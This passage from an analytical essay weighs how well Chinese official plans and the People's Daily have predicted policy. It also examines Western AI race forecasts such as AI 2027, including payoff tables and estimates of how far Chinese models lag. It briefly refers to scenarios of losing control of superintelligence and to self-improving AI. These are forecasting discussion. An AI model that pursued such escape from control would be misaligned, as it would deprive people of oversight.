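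It is harder to tell whether these texts make war more likely. Xi might attack because inflated reports convince him that the PLA is ready, or hold back because he doesn't believe them, and we can't tell which from officers' public writing. That writing is better evidence of how a crisis might escalate out of control once it had begun, but it doesn't show how often real units let software set the pace. Exercises would show this sooner than articles. Still, after eight years of repetition, a *PLA Daily* commentary that left out the commander's final say would be worth noticing, because the omission would probably be deliberate.

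## How well have Chinese plans predicted what happened?

Treating a missing phrase in the *PLA Daily* as a warning assumes that Chinese official texts have foreshadowed events before. Many old plans set numerical targets whose deadlines have passed, so readers can check that assumption by comparing the targets with what happened. Researchers can also check whether changes in the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, published since 1946, came before changes in policy.

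### Targets and outcomes

Most of the measurable goals come from Made in China 2025, the State Council's 2015 programme to move Chinese industry into ten advanced sectors. An advisory body then published a technical roadmap, the Green Book, with more than 250 targets. The Green Book is not officially binding, but a vice premier publicly endorsed it. It drew on consultations with 48 academics and more than 400 industry representatives, and generally based its targets on forecasts of markets and technology. Its targets are therefore closer to predictions than most plan targets are.

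Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, checked the results for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The table uses their figures, except for the AI industry outcome, which comes from Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026).

| Goal | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry above 400 billion yuan (2017 AI plan) | 2025 | More than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 |
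| Half of the chips that Chinese industry uses made in China | 2020 | 16.6 percent in 2020; about 30 percent likely by the end of 2025 |
| Half of chipmaking equipment made in China | 2020 | 16 percent in the third quarter of 2024 |
| Sales of 3 million Chinese electric and hybrid cars | 2025 | 3.5 million in 2021 |
| Train makers earn 40 percent of their sales abroad | 2025 | 16 percent between 2020 and 2023 |
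| 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power | 2030 | Reached in July 2024 |

All six figures were poor predictions, including the three that officials can celebrate. The AI industry was three times as large as the target and had already passed the 2017 plan's goal for 2030. The chip share was a third of what the Green Book projected. Anyone who used these figures as forecasts would have been right about the direction of change in most cases but badly wrong about its size.

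For chips, the Green Book set no explicit target for self-sufficiency and instead projected how the industry and its market would grow. This made its figure the closest to a real forecast, but it was also one of the furthest off. Dan Kim and John VerWey, two analysts whom Blaugher and colleagues cite, say it needed "highly questionable assumptions and highly optimistic growth projections". State-led investment in chips did pass 150 billion dollars by 2024, about three times what the United States set aside under its own chip law. It paid for a lot of growth in older types of chip, and Chinese firms' share of world capacity for these rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. The most advanced chips stayed out of reach.

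Blaugher and colleagues find that Chinese firms struggled where a few foreign companies guarded the key know-how, or where progress depended on basic research. They did well where they could improve a known product on the factory floor and make it cheaper by producing more of it. American export controls also slowed China's chip industry from October 2022, and no planner in 2015 could have predicted when those would begin.

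This pattern is probably more useful for AI than any overall success rate. Fitting existing AI tools into factories and phones closely resembles the electric-car problem. Matching the best foreign chips is the same problem the earlier plan failed to solve. A scientific breakthrough on the way to AGI would depend on basic research, where the record is weakest.

### Floors and stretches

China tends to set low targets in its clean-energy plans and then beat them. It reached its wind and solar goal six years early and its electric-car goal four years early. Two cases don't prove a general rule, but officials who have to answer for their targets have reason to set them low. Subsidies and growing scale also brought costs down in these industries.

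The chip figures were under the opposite pressure. Made in China 2025 called for 70 percent self-sufficiency in basic components and materials across the economy, and Blaugher and colleagues think the Green Book probably raised some targets to fit. Forecasters should therefore ask whether a target is an easy minimum or an ambitious goal before using it. The AI Plus adoption goal for 2030 could be either, depending on what officials decide to count as adoption.

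Some minimum targets were so low that meeting them is little evidence that planners can see ahead. The Green Book set a target for Chinese technology to hold over 80 percent of the home market for new-energy generating equipment by 2025, but Chinese companies already had more than 95 percent of the wind turbine market in 2015. It also set a target for 20 to 30 innovative drugs to enter production by 2025, and Chinese regulators approved 26 in 2022 alone. To test planners' foresight, we need goals that the existing trend wouldn't have met anyway.

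This is one reason why people who grade the same plan disagree so much:

- Blaugher and colleagues find that China broadly met its goals in five of the ten sectors.
- The South China Morning Post counted more than 260 individual targets and found that China had met 86 percent of them.
- An academic whom CKGSB's *Made in China 2025* quotes puts the share at 60 to 70 percent. (CKGSB is a Chinese business school.)
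- The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China judged that China had become a technological leader in three sectors and still relied heavily on foreign suppliers in seven.

A count of individual targets gives an easy goal the same weight as a goal for advanced chips. The result also depends on the measure. In robotics, The Wire China's analysts looked at how many robots Chinese factories had installed and called it a success, while Blaugher and colleagues looked at how many of those robots were Chinese and called it a failure. The American research firm Rhodium Group says in *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy* that outcomes followed the plan's ambitions to a striking degree, with gaps in high-end chips, aerospace and biomedicine. The other graders agree with Rhodium about where China fell short, though they disagree about the overall score.

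### Who does the counting?

Officials who report on their own goals have an incentive to choose a generous definition or include doubtful cases. Outsiders can check little of the AI figure, for example. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) first reported the estimate of 1.2 trillion yuan, which came from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. Three months later the industry minister announced that the country had passed that amount.

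A news item from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) gives the same 1.2 trillion, but as the figure expected for 2026 after growth of nearly 30 percent that year, which implies about 930 billion for 2025. The item may be mistaken, and either figure is well above the target of 400 billion. But the uncertainty about the year makes 1.2 trillion a bad basis for calculating a growth rate, and nobody has shown that "core AI industry" covers the same companies as it did in 2017.

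The best check on whether a Chinese plan predicted what happened is data collected by people with no stake in the plan. European sales data, which Chinese officials don't control, show that Chinese brands' share of the European Union's electric-car market rose from less than 1 percent to 8 percent in four years. AI adoption inside Chinese offices won't produce comparable foreign data.

The wording of official texts may sometimes be more informative than official numbers. The Mercatus Center's *Words Speak Louder Than Numbers* estimated the severity of the Covid-19 outbreak by comparing the language of *People's Daily* at the time with its coverage of the 2003 SARS epidemic. The paper's estimate diverged sharply from the official case count. However, the method measures how alarmed the coverage was, and editors can be more or less alarmed than the facts justify.

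Counting mentions of a policy doesn't reliably show how committed the leadership is to it either. The Wire China reports that *People's Daily* at one point wrote about Made in China 2025 an average of six days a week. After foreign governments objected, Beijing played the plan down in public but intensified the effort, according to NBC Connecticut. A reader who only counted mentions would have concluded that the leadership had lost interest.

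### How the Policy Change Index works

In *Reading China*, Chan and Zhong (2018) looked at where articles appeared in *People's Daily* instead of how often a subject came up. They start from the idea that the Party uses the newspaper to prepare people for policies before it introduces them. In May 1978, for example, the newspaper ran an article arguing that practice was the only test of truth, which undercut the claim that whatever Mao had decided must stand. Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms began that December.

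The front page shows what the editors consider most important. Chan and Zhong built their Policy Change Index from nearly 2 million articles in five steps:

1. They take all the articles from a five-year period. A machine-learning program reads each one, along with details such as its length and the day of the week, and learns to guess whether it ran on the front page.
2. They hold back a fifth of the articles during training and measure how well the program guesses on those.
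3. They give the program the articles from the next three months and measure its performance again.
4. The index for that quarter is the gap between the two scores.
5. They move the five-year period forward by three months and start over.

The score needs some care because only about 12 percent of the articles reached the front page. A program that always guessed "inside page" would be right 88 percent of the time without having learned anything. Chan and Zhong therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the program's front-page guesses that were correct) with recall (the share of real front-page articles that it found):

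F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Index = | F1 on the five-year period − F1 on the next quarter |

Suppose 140 of the held-back articles ran on the front page. The program picks 100, and 70 of those are correct. Its precision is 0.7, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.58. If the score falls to 0.40 in the next quarter, the index is 0.18, and the editors have probably changed their minds about what belongs on the front page. (These numbers are invented.)

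Change usually shows up as a drop in the score, as it did in early 2004. The program had learned from the late 1990s onwards that market reforms were front-page news, but articles on rural support, poverty and state firms began to replace those on reform. More than a year later, Hu Jintao's government slowed the reforms and launched social policies under the slogan "Harmonious Society".

The index ignores the sign of the gap, so a rise in the score also counts. Before 1993, reformers and conservatives were fighting over economic policy, so pro-market articles only sometimes made the front page, and the program predicted their placement poorly. In early 1993 the editors became consistent, and its predictions suddenly improved.

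The program can't explain what is changing. For that, people have to read a sample of the articles it got wrong.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The published index runs from 1951 to early 2019. Chan and Zhong compare it with 13 major events that historians of China's economy broadly agree on. They report that the index jumped months before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the reforms of 1978, the reform drive of 1993 and the slowdown of 2005. It also jumped in early 2013, before Xi's first big initiatives.

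It gave no advance warning of the Cultural Revolution in 1966, which Mao began as a covert move against rivals, or of the 2008 stimulus package, a response to a sudden financial crisis. It completely missed the 1989 crackdown and the pause in reform that followed. *People's Daily* printed one article about the suppression on 4 June, barely over a hundred characters long.

Chan and Zhong say the index has made no major false alarms, but it's hard to be sure because they set no cut-off for how big a jump must be to count. The index's jump in early 1993 is less impressive as a prediction than it looks. The Party had publicly endorsed the slogan "socialist market economy" in October 1992, so an ordinary reader of the newspaper already knew which way policy was heading. The 2004 jump is better evidence, since it came before Hu first used the new slogan that September.

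Even a good index of this kind is much more useful when it jumps than when it doesn't. Suppose it jumps before half of all major changes, and also in one of every 20 quarters when no change is coming. A jump then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.05, or 10, so it multiplies the odds of a major change by 10. A quarter without a jump has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, so it only roughly halves the odds. The real rates are unknown, and 13 events in seven decades are too few to estimate them well.

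There are technical reasons for caution too. The program represents words using a language tool trained on *People's Daily* up to 2017, so even its test on the 1950s contains a little information from later years. Chan and Zhong chose the five-year period after trying several lengths, though they get a similar pattern with two and ten years. Their code is public, but they can't release the newspaper data, which makes it harder for others to repeat the work.

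Forecasts made before the event are a fairer test, but there are only a few. In spring 2019, the index suggested that China would not make the structural changes that American trade negotiators wanted, and the talks broke down two weeks later. *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* (Zhong, 2024) counts this as a success. It also credits the index with picking up a sudden emphasis on military power in 2020, months before China acted more aggressively near Taiwan and on the Indian border. Zhong co-created the index and chose these examples to promote it, so the failures are probably missing.

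Hong Kong was a harder case. In *The “Value” of Propaganda*, Chan and Zhong trained a second program on the newspaper's coverage of the 1989 protests to guess an article's date from its wording, then gave it articles about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. On 5 August the coverage resembled that of 26 May 1989, nine days before the crackdown. It softened to the level of 8 May 1989 after a trade deal in October, then became harsher again.

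No crackdown like the one in 1989 followed. According to the Policy Change Index project's website, the issue came up again in 2020, when Beijing instead pushed through a national security law for Hong Kong. Readers could judge fairly well from the newspaper's tone how seriously the leadership took the protests, but they could not reliably predict what it would do about them. The same may be true of the warnings about AI and human survival in *Qiushi*.

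The project has since tried to track individual officials. Policy Change Index's *All the Chinese President's Men* reports that then foreign minister Qin Gang's standing in the newspaper's coverage began to fall in late June 2023, weeks before rumours of his removal spread. The researchers had followed 28 politicians by then, and they present these results as preliminary.

### No test on AI

None of the 13 events concerns AI. The index covers the whole newspaper, so even a complete change in AI policy might not move it if most of the front page stayed the same. In the second quarter of 2024, less than a year before the Politburo held its study session on AI, the index was near its lowest point ever.

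A version for AI alone may be possible, but there would be very few turning points to test it on. The obvious ones are the 2017 plan, the response to ChatGPT in 2023 and AI Plus in 2025.

In banking, another narrow field, the best clues to new rules came from other parts of the government, not from *People's Daily*. Hsu and Fan (2021), in *Predicting Chinese Banking Policy Incidence*, tried to explain how many banking rules regulators issued each month between 2005 and 2017. The number of rules from the foreign exchange regulator and the number of construction policies from the State Council helped. Mentions of economic reform or financial risk in *People's Daily* didn't, and neither did interest rates or prices. The paper is exploratory and counts mentions, which is cruder than Chan and Zhong's method. But if AI regulators behave the same way, neighbouring agencies might be a better guide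 to when the next AI rule is coming than the Party's newspaper.

### Which way does AI policy change?

*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) provides more direct evidence on AI policy. It compares pairs of official directives, one earlier and one later, to determine whether they govern the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continues, expands, restricts or reverses the earlier one. Experts labelled 1,000 pairs, and the researchers trained a language model on those labels. The model agreed with the labels about as well as two experts agreed with each other.

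They applied it to Chinese documents on AI up to 2024. Under Xi it compared 65,311 pairs, of which 93 percent turned out to be unrelated. The rest divided as follows:

| What the later directive did | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Continued the policy | 3,109 |
| Expanded it | 1,147 |
| Restricted it | 86 |
| Reversed it | 18 |

About 71 percent of the related pairs showed no real change, and 92 percent of the changes were expansions. A forecaster with no other information would usually be right to predict that the next document on a Chinese AI policy will continue or expand it.

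The experts counted new obligations and stricter requirements as expansion, along with wider coverage and more money. A rule that relaxed the duties of AI companies would count as a restriction. The figures show that the state rarely withdraws from an area of AI policy once it has entered it. They don't support Chang and colleagues' claim that Chinese AI policy has not steadily tightened, contrary to how Western media often portray it, because steady tightening would also appear in their table as a long run of expansions.

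Changes were most common when the later document in a pair was national, at 9.7 percent of pairs, compared with 7.6 percent for ministries and 1.6 percent for provinces. Provincial officials mainly repeat and carry out what Beijing has decided, though the rate varied by province, from 0.5 percent in Jilin to 15.5 percent in Anhui. For a forecaster, one new sentence in a State Council document is usually more informative than dozens of provincial plans.

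These percentages depend on how the researchers chose the pairs, so they don't measure how often Chinese policy changes in general. The labels are also rough. When two experts both labeled a pair as continuation, expansion or restriction, they chose the same label in only 7 of 20 cases. Above all, the study describes past changes, and nobody has yet used it to predict a new one.

### Sudden reversals

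Nearly all of these methods depend on the leadership wanting to announce a change or prepare people for it, and sometimes it wants to do neither. Xi defended strict Covid controls for nearly three years, then dropped them at the start of December 2022. The China Leadership Monitor calls this the most dramatic reversal of a signature policy for which Xi had claimed enormous credit. A forecaster counting past directives would have expected strict controls to continue up to the last week.

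The wording also hid the reversal. Chang and colleagues point out that the government had introduced the controls to stop an epidemic but justified lifting them by citing economic growth and social stability. A reader looking for an admission that the health policy had changed would have found very little. If Beijing ever reversed its position on open AI models, it could likewise do so in a document about trade or national security. The study's collection also leaves out secret documents and the Party's internal papers, where such decisions would appear first.

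### What to trust the texts for

Official texts are most reliable about where the state will put its money and attention. Chips, electric cars and solar power all received the support that the plans promised, whether or not the targets were met. The texts are next most reliable about the direction of regulation, at least in the sense that the state will do more in an area. They are less reliable about quantities, and the error depends on whether officials set a target as a minimum or as an ambitious goal.

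Chinese plans are worst at predicting technical breakthroughs and their dates. Planners can order spending but not discoveries, and their expert advisers have trouble naming technologies that nobody has built yet. Someone who read the chip plans in 2015 could have learned that Beijing would spend heavily for at least a decade, but would have been at least five years off on when half the chips used in China would be Chinese.

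## What do Western forecasts assume about China?

Western forecasters also publish dated predictions, some about the Chinese government as well as AI. Most start from the race assumption. Five works show how forecasters use it, though they are too few to represent everyone writing on the subject.

The most detailed of these forecasts is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the blog of the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, argues that the United States must reach superintelligence first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) proposes deterrence by sabotage.

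*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. On the prediction market Manifold, users bet play money on parts of the *AI 2027* scenario in *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*

| Work | What China does | What supports this | Chinese official texts cited |
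|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues | Nationalises AI research in mid-2026; steals a leading American model in February 2027 | Estimates of chip supply; news and think-tank reports on smuggling and spying | None in its account of China up to April 2027 |
| *Situational Awareness* | Mobilises for a race to AGI at some future point | The military value of superintelligence | None in the passages that critics quote |
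| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Sabotages a rival's bid for dominance, and faces the same threat | Comparison with nuclear deterrence | None in the passages that critics quote |
| US congressional commission | Competes for AGI | The recommendation takes a race for granted | None in the recommendation |
| Manifold | Nationalises AI research by late 2026 (9 percent chance) | Users' bets | None; the question comes from *AI 2027* |

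The quoted arguments don't depend on any Chinese text. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, then any government that understands this will want it, whatever is in its plans. Short quotations can't show, however, that Aschenbrenner or Hendrycks and colleagues never consulted a Chinese text.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. It contrasts this with the extinction doctrine, in which people lose control of superintelligence, and the replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over much human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power. China's civilian plans fit the replacement doctrine well, and Qing Yuan's warning in *Qiushi* is close to the extinction doctrine. The dominance doctrine, which matters most to the race assumption, has the least support in the Chinese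 texts.

Even Aschenbrenner treated Chinese mobilisation as still to come. The passage that Amadori and colleagues quote begins "If and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes". Aschenbrenner expected that once the United States was clearly winning, China would accept limits on the technology in return for peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

In some forecasts, American policy determines what China achieves. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models, and democracies keep their lead. In the other, the United States doesn't act, and Chinese companies catch up. The scenarios may be right about the effect of chips, but they leave out any decision made in Beijing. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants Washington to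 restrain.

### China in *AI 2027*

In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. Its best company, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call DeepCent, is about six months behind the leading American company. China's leader has preferred factories to software, but hawks in the Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the AI race.

He then starts to nationalise AI research. Companies first share ideas, and over the following year the best researchers join one group led by DeepCent. A new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant receives more than 80 percent of China's new AI chips. The chips aren't enough, because the weaker Chinese models speed up research less. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the American company's best model. The American president answers with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

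*AI 2027* is specific enough to check, and Chinese sources that were public in April 2025 already contradicted some of its background. It gives "lack of government support" as one reason why China was short of computing power, but the Bank of China had announced its trillion-yuan AI programme three months earlier. It also describes a leader who had tried to avoid a big push on AI, although the State Council's first AI plan was already nearly eight years old.

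The scenario's picture of a leadership that cares more about physical industry than about software companies fits AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan fairly well, though both came out after the scenario. But the scenario did not anticipate that Beijing could make a very large push on AI that was mostly about using the technology.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded their own scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They judged its account of early 2026, which concerned the automation of coding, very accurate, but the part on mid-2026 more of a miss. "We aren't China experts", they wrote, but they thought they would probably have heard if the Party had merged the country's AI projects. They still considered 12 percent a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power, but had too little data to grade their prediction for the largest Chinese company's computing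 power.

### Did the West invent the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubted in 2025 that China was racing towards AGI, also says the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

Rendall and colleagues mostly agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. Some Americans probably believe China is racing, they write, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials do and gain from competitive policies. Rendall and colleagues also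 doubt that Washington is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China.

People who want less regulation have used the idea of an AI race to argue for it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri doesn't try to settle whether there is a race, but argues that giving up safety rules wouldn't keep a country ahead even if there were one, because rivals copy advances within months.

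The claim that Americans created the story of an AI race with China is more accurate about the Chinese state than about Chinese industry. By mid-2026, Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic on self-improving AI, and Washington did not invent that rivalry. Americans added the idea of a state project to build AGI, in a race only one country can win. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, calls it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

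### When does China's intention matter?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it alone can dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
- Some other country is racing, or probably will.

They show that its supporters see racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The table compares their payoffs for that view with invented payoffs for a world where racing makes a catastrophe much more likely, even for the winner. Each number is what a country gets for its own choice, and higher is better.

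| View of racing | Own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing pays | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Racing pays | Race | 4 | 2 |
| Racing is dangerous | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Racing is dangerous | Race | 2 | 1 |

If racing is the better choice whatever a rival does, China's intentions don't affect the decision. Against a rival that holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. Against a rival that races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Anyone who accepts these payoffs doesn't need the Chinese texts to decide whether to race.

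If racing is dangerous, the best choice depends on the probability *p* that Beijing races. Racing is worth 2(1 − p) + p and holding back is worth 3(1 − p), so racing is better only if *p* is above one half. Errors in estimating *p* therefore have serious consequences.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument in words. They grant that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and point out that a country can influence whether its opponent races.

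Building on that last point, Rendall and colleagues think China isn't visibly racing but may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. Suppose *p*, the probability that China races, is 20 percent if the United States holds back and 70 percent if it races. With the dangerous payoffs, holding back has an expected payoff of 2.4 and racing 1.3. But an American government that chose to race would probably see China race too and conclude that the forecast had been right.

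The forecasts describe the dangers of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. Losing control is their main concern, because developers can build AGI faster by neglecting safety, and the least careful competitor may finish first.

The argument that belief in a race could cause one is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it yet. American restraint doesn't guarantee Chinese restraint. Huawei's Eric Xu answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by suggesting that Chinese developers might need to speed up. One executive's reply is weak evidence about the Politburo, but it suggests that American calls for restraint could also encourage China to accelerate.

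### What would China do after a shock?

The best defence of the race forecasts is that they describe how China might react to events that haven't happened yet. A plan approved in March 2026 sets out what officials want under present conditions, but gives little indication of what they would do if an American company announced that its AI had begun to improve itself without help. In *AI 2027*, China's leader cares mainly about manufacturing until he changes his mind, so a Chinese plan full of factories and adoption targets fits the scenario's account of the period before that change.

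This is a strong reply, since no plan mentioned the sudden end of the Covid controls either. The plans are evidence that a race has not already begun, but they are little help in distinguishing a government that would race after a shock from one that wouldn't.

This defence is hard to test, though, because Kokotajlo and colleagues named no specific event that would wake China up, only hawks warning about a growing race. A forecaster can therefore always say that the real shock is still to come. 2026 has had several possible triggers, including the attack on Hugging Face and the arrival of models that American companies thought too good at hacking to release freely. Chinese officials responded with warnings, talks and a new safety framework, but they didn't merge the companies. Perhaps none of these events would make a government fear permanent defeat, but they are the closest thing to a test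 so far.

It is also unclear which way a shocked government would move, and the same group of forecasters has now described both directions. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the American and Chinese governments acting together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual *AI 2040* authors give this a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly damaged within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on.

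That objection applies equally to *AI 2027*, where Beijing changes in the opposite direction. In both stories the leadership comes to believe in superintelligence, and the authors choose what it does next. A forecaster could do better by assigning a probability to each possible reaction: a merged national project, more money for many competing companies, a deal with Washington, or little change.

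### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between American and Chinese AI is easier to measure than intentions. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. No other open-weight model scored better. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

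Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the lag was about twice as long for hacking skills. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported a gap of about four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. They suspected that the true gap was larger, because a four-month gap would have meant that a Chinese company already had a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and they thought none did.

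The six months predicted in *AI 2027* therefore looks about right, which supports the scenario's view that talented Chinese companies could do a lot with few chips.

These measurements leave out unreleased models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, but they have fewer chips, so their unreleased models are probably not as far ahead of their public ones. If so, the gap between the best American and Chinese private models is longer than three months.

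A short lag is also a bigger disadvantage when progress is fast. If abilities double every four months, a company three months behind has about 60 percent of the leader's abilities. If they double every two months, it has about 35 percent. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion. The small gap of late 2026 doesn't refute this. Abiri points out that the difference in scores between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, but people still did most of the research during that period.

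The lag does weaken another part of Aschenbrenner's case. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The clearly wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. This matters for the essay's geopolitical argument because a country can hardly use its lead to dictate terms if anyone can download a model almost as good a few months later. That would change if an intelligence explosion began, or if the Chinese government stopped its companies from publishing their weights.

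### Too slow on AI, too fast on Beijing

Most people have underestimated AI. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (forecasters with excellent track records) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached 100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94 percent by September.

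*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction, predicting somewhat faster progress than has occurred, though progress has been faster than nearly everyone else predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario in 2025, while scores on a coding benchmark were behind it.

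This affects how to grade the prediction about China. The scenario, published in April 2025, placed China's awakening about 15 months later. If events are running at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed, the awakening should come 17 to 21 months after publication, between late August 2026 and mid-January 2027. The authors' August verdict was therefore slightly early. December is a fairer time to check, and there is still no public sign of a merged national project. At that pace, the theft of an American model would happen between April and November 2027, so it is too early to call that prediction wrong.

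Lifland and colleagues now forecast when AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it, so their newer dates don't depend much on Beijing. That assumption makes the forecast clearer, but readers who want to know what will happen have to add their own assumptions about both governments.

### Who has neglected the Chinese texts?

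*AI 2027* does neglect Chinese official sources, at least in the part of the story that sets up the race. Its links on China up to April 2027 go to reports by Reuters, the BBC, *The Economist*, the American think tank CNAS and others, and to chip industry news, but never to a Chinese plan or speech. Two of its background claims were wrong, and a reader of the 2017 plan and the financial news from Beijing could have caught the errors.

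The AI Futures Project has studied China's technical capabilities more closely than its government's stated goals. In June 2026 it published a forecast of how quickly Chinese companies will master photolithography, the process that prints circuits on chips.

Some of the critics also rely on secondary sources. Rendall and colleagues support their claim that China isn't visibly racing with a newsletter, a magazine essay, a blog post and articles from *Nature* and NBC News, all in English. Some of those writers follow Chinese sources, but the paper's readers get the evidence second-hand. The claim is probably right, though China's plans and budgets would have supported it better.

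Plenty of people in Washington read Chinese official documents, so the charge doesn't hold for Western writing on China as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) runs a China AI Initiative that draws on Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. The specialists in DigiChina's forum were analysing the Five-Year Plan in the month it came out. Even the commission that called for a Manhattan Project later published the target-by-target check of Made in China 2025. In this small sample, the people who forecast AGI mostly don't read these documents, and their work seldom cites the people who do.

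Western forecasts sometimes read Chinese plans carelessly rather than ignoring them. Abiri reports that in March 2025 OpenAI warned the American government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The date probably comes from China's 2017 AI plan, but that plan's 2030 goal concerned innovation and industry, not AGI. OpenAI was asking for lighter regulation at the time, so it had little reason to explain the difference.

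People can also doubt a dramatic prediction without reading Chinese. The Manifold users who gave nationalisation a 9 percent chance were betting on a question from an American scenario. They may have assumed, as experienced forecasters often do, that governments rarely take over an industry by a particular date.

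## How should a risk forecast change?

An estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe combines several smaller estimates. Chinese texts are useful for some of these and nearly useless for others. The table lists four parts of a forecast, with a judgement on each. The sizes are rough, and another careful reader of the same documents could double or halve them.

| Part of the forecast | Direction of change | Size of change |
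|---|---|---|
| When dangerous capabilities arrive | Hardly any | A few months at most |
| Whether the Chinese state races for AGI | Less likely before 2028 | Up to two fifths lower; much less if a programme would be secret or start late |
| How widely people deploy AI | Wider and sooner | Large for phones, assistants and agents; unclear for the share of work AI does |
| How well officials and companies handle warnings | Slightly better, for a forecaster who thought Beijing ignored them | Small until binding rules cover severe risks |

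### Capabilities

Chinese sources offer forecasters little help with dates. China's planners give none for AGI, and the engineers' surveys that do give dates failed to foresee large language models. Recent Chinese writing on self-improving AI relies heavily on American companies. For example, *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, traces the idea to the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, and to later work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Its evidence that the process has begun comes from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so forecasters who have read those companies' reports have already taken it into account.

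More companies are now trying to build AI that improves itself, including some in China, and this is one small reason to expect earlier dates. Zhipu wants a model that trains itself, and jacquesthibs reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". With more teams trying, one is slightly more likely to succeed early, though the Chinese teams have fewer chips.

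### Deployment

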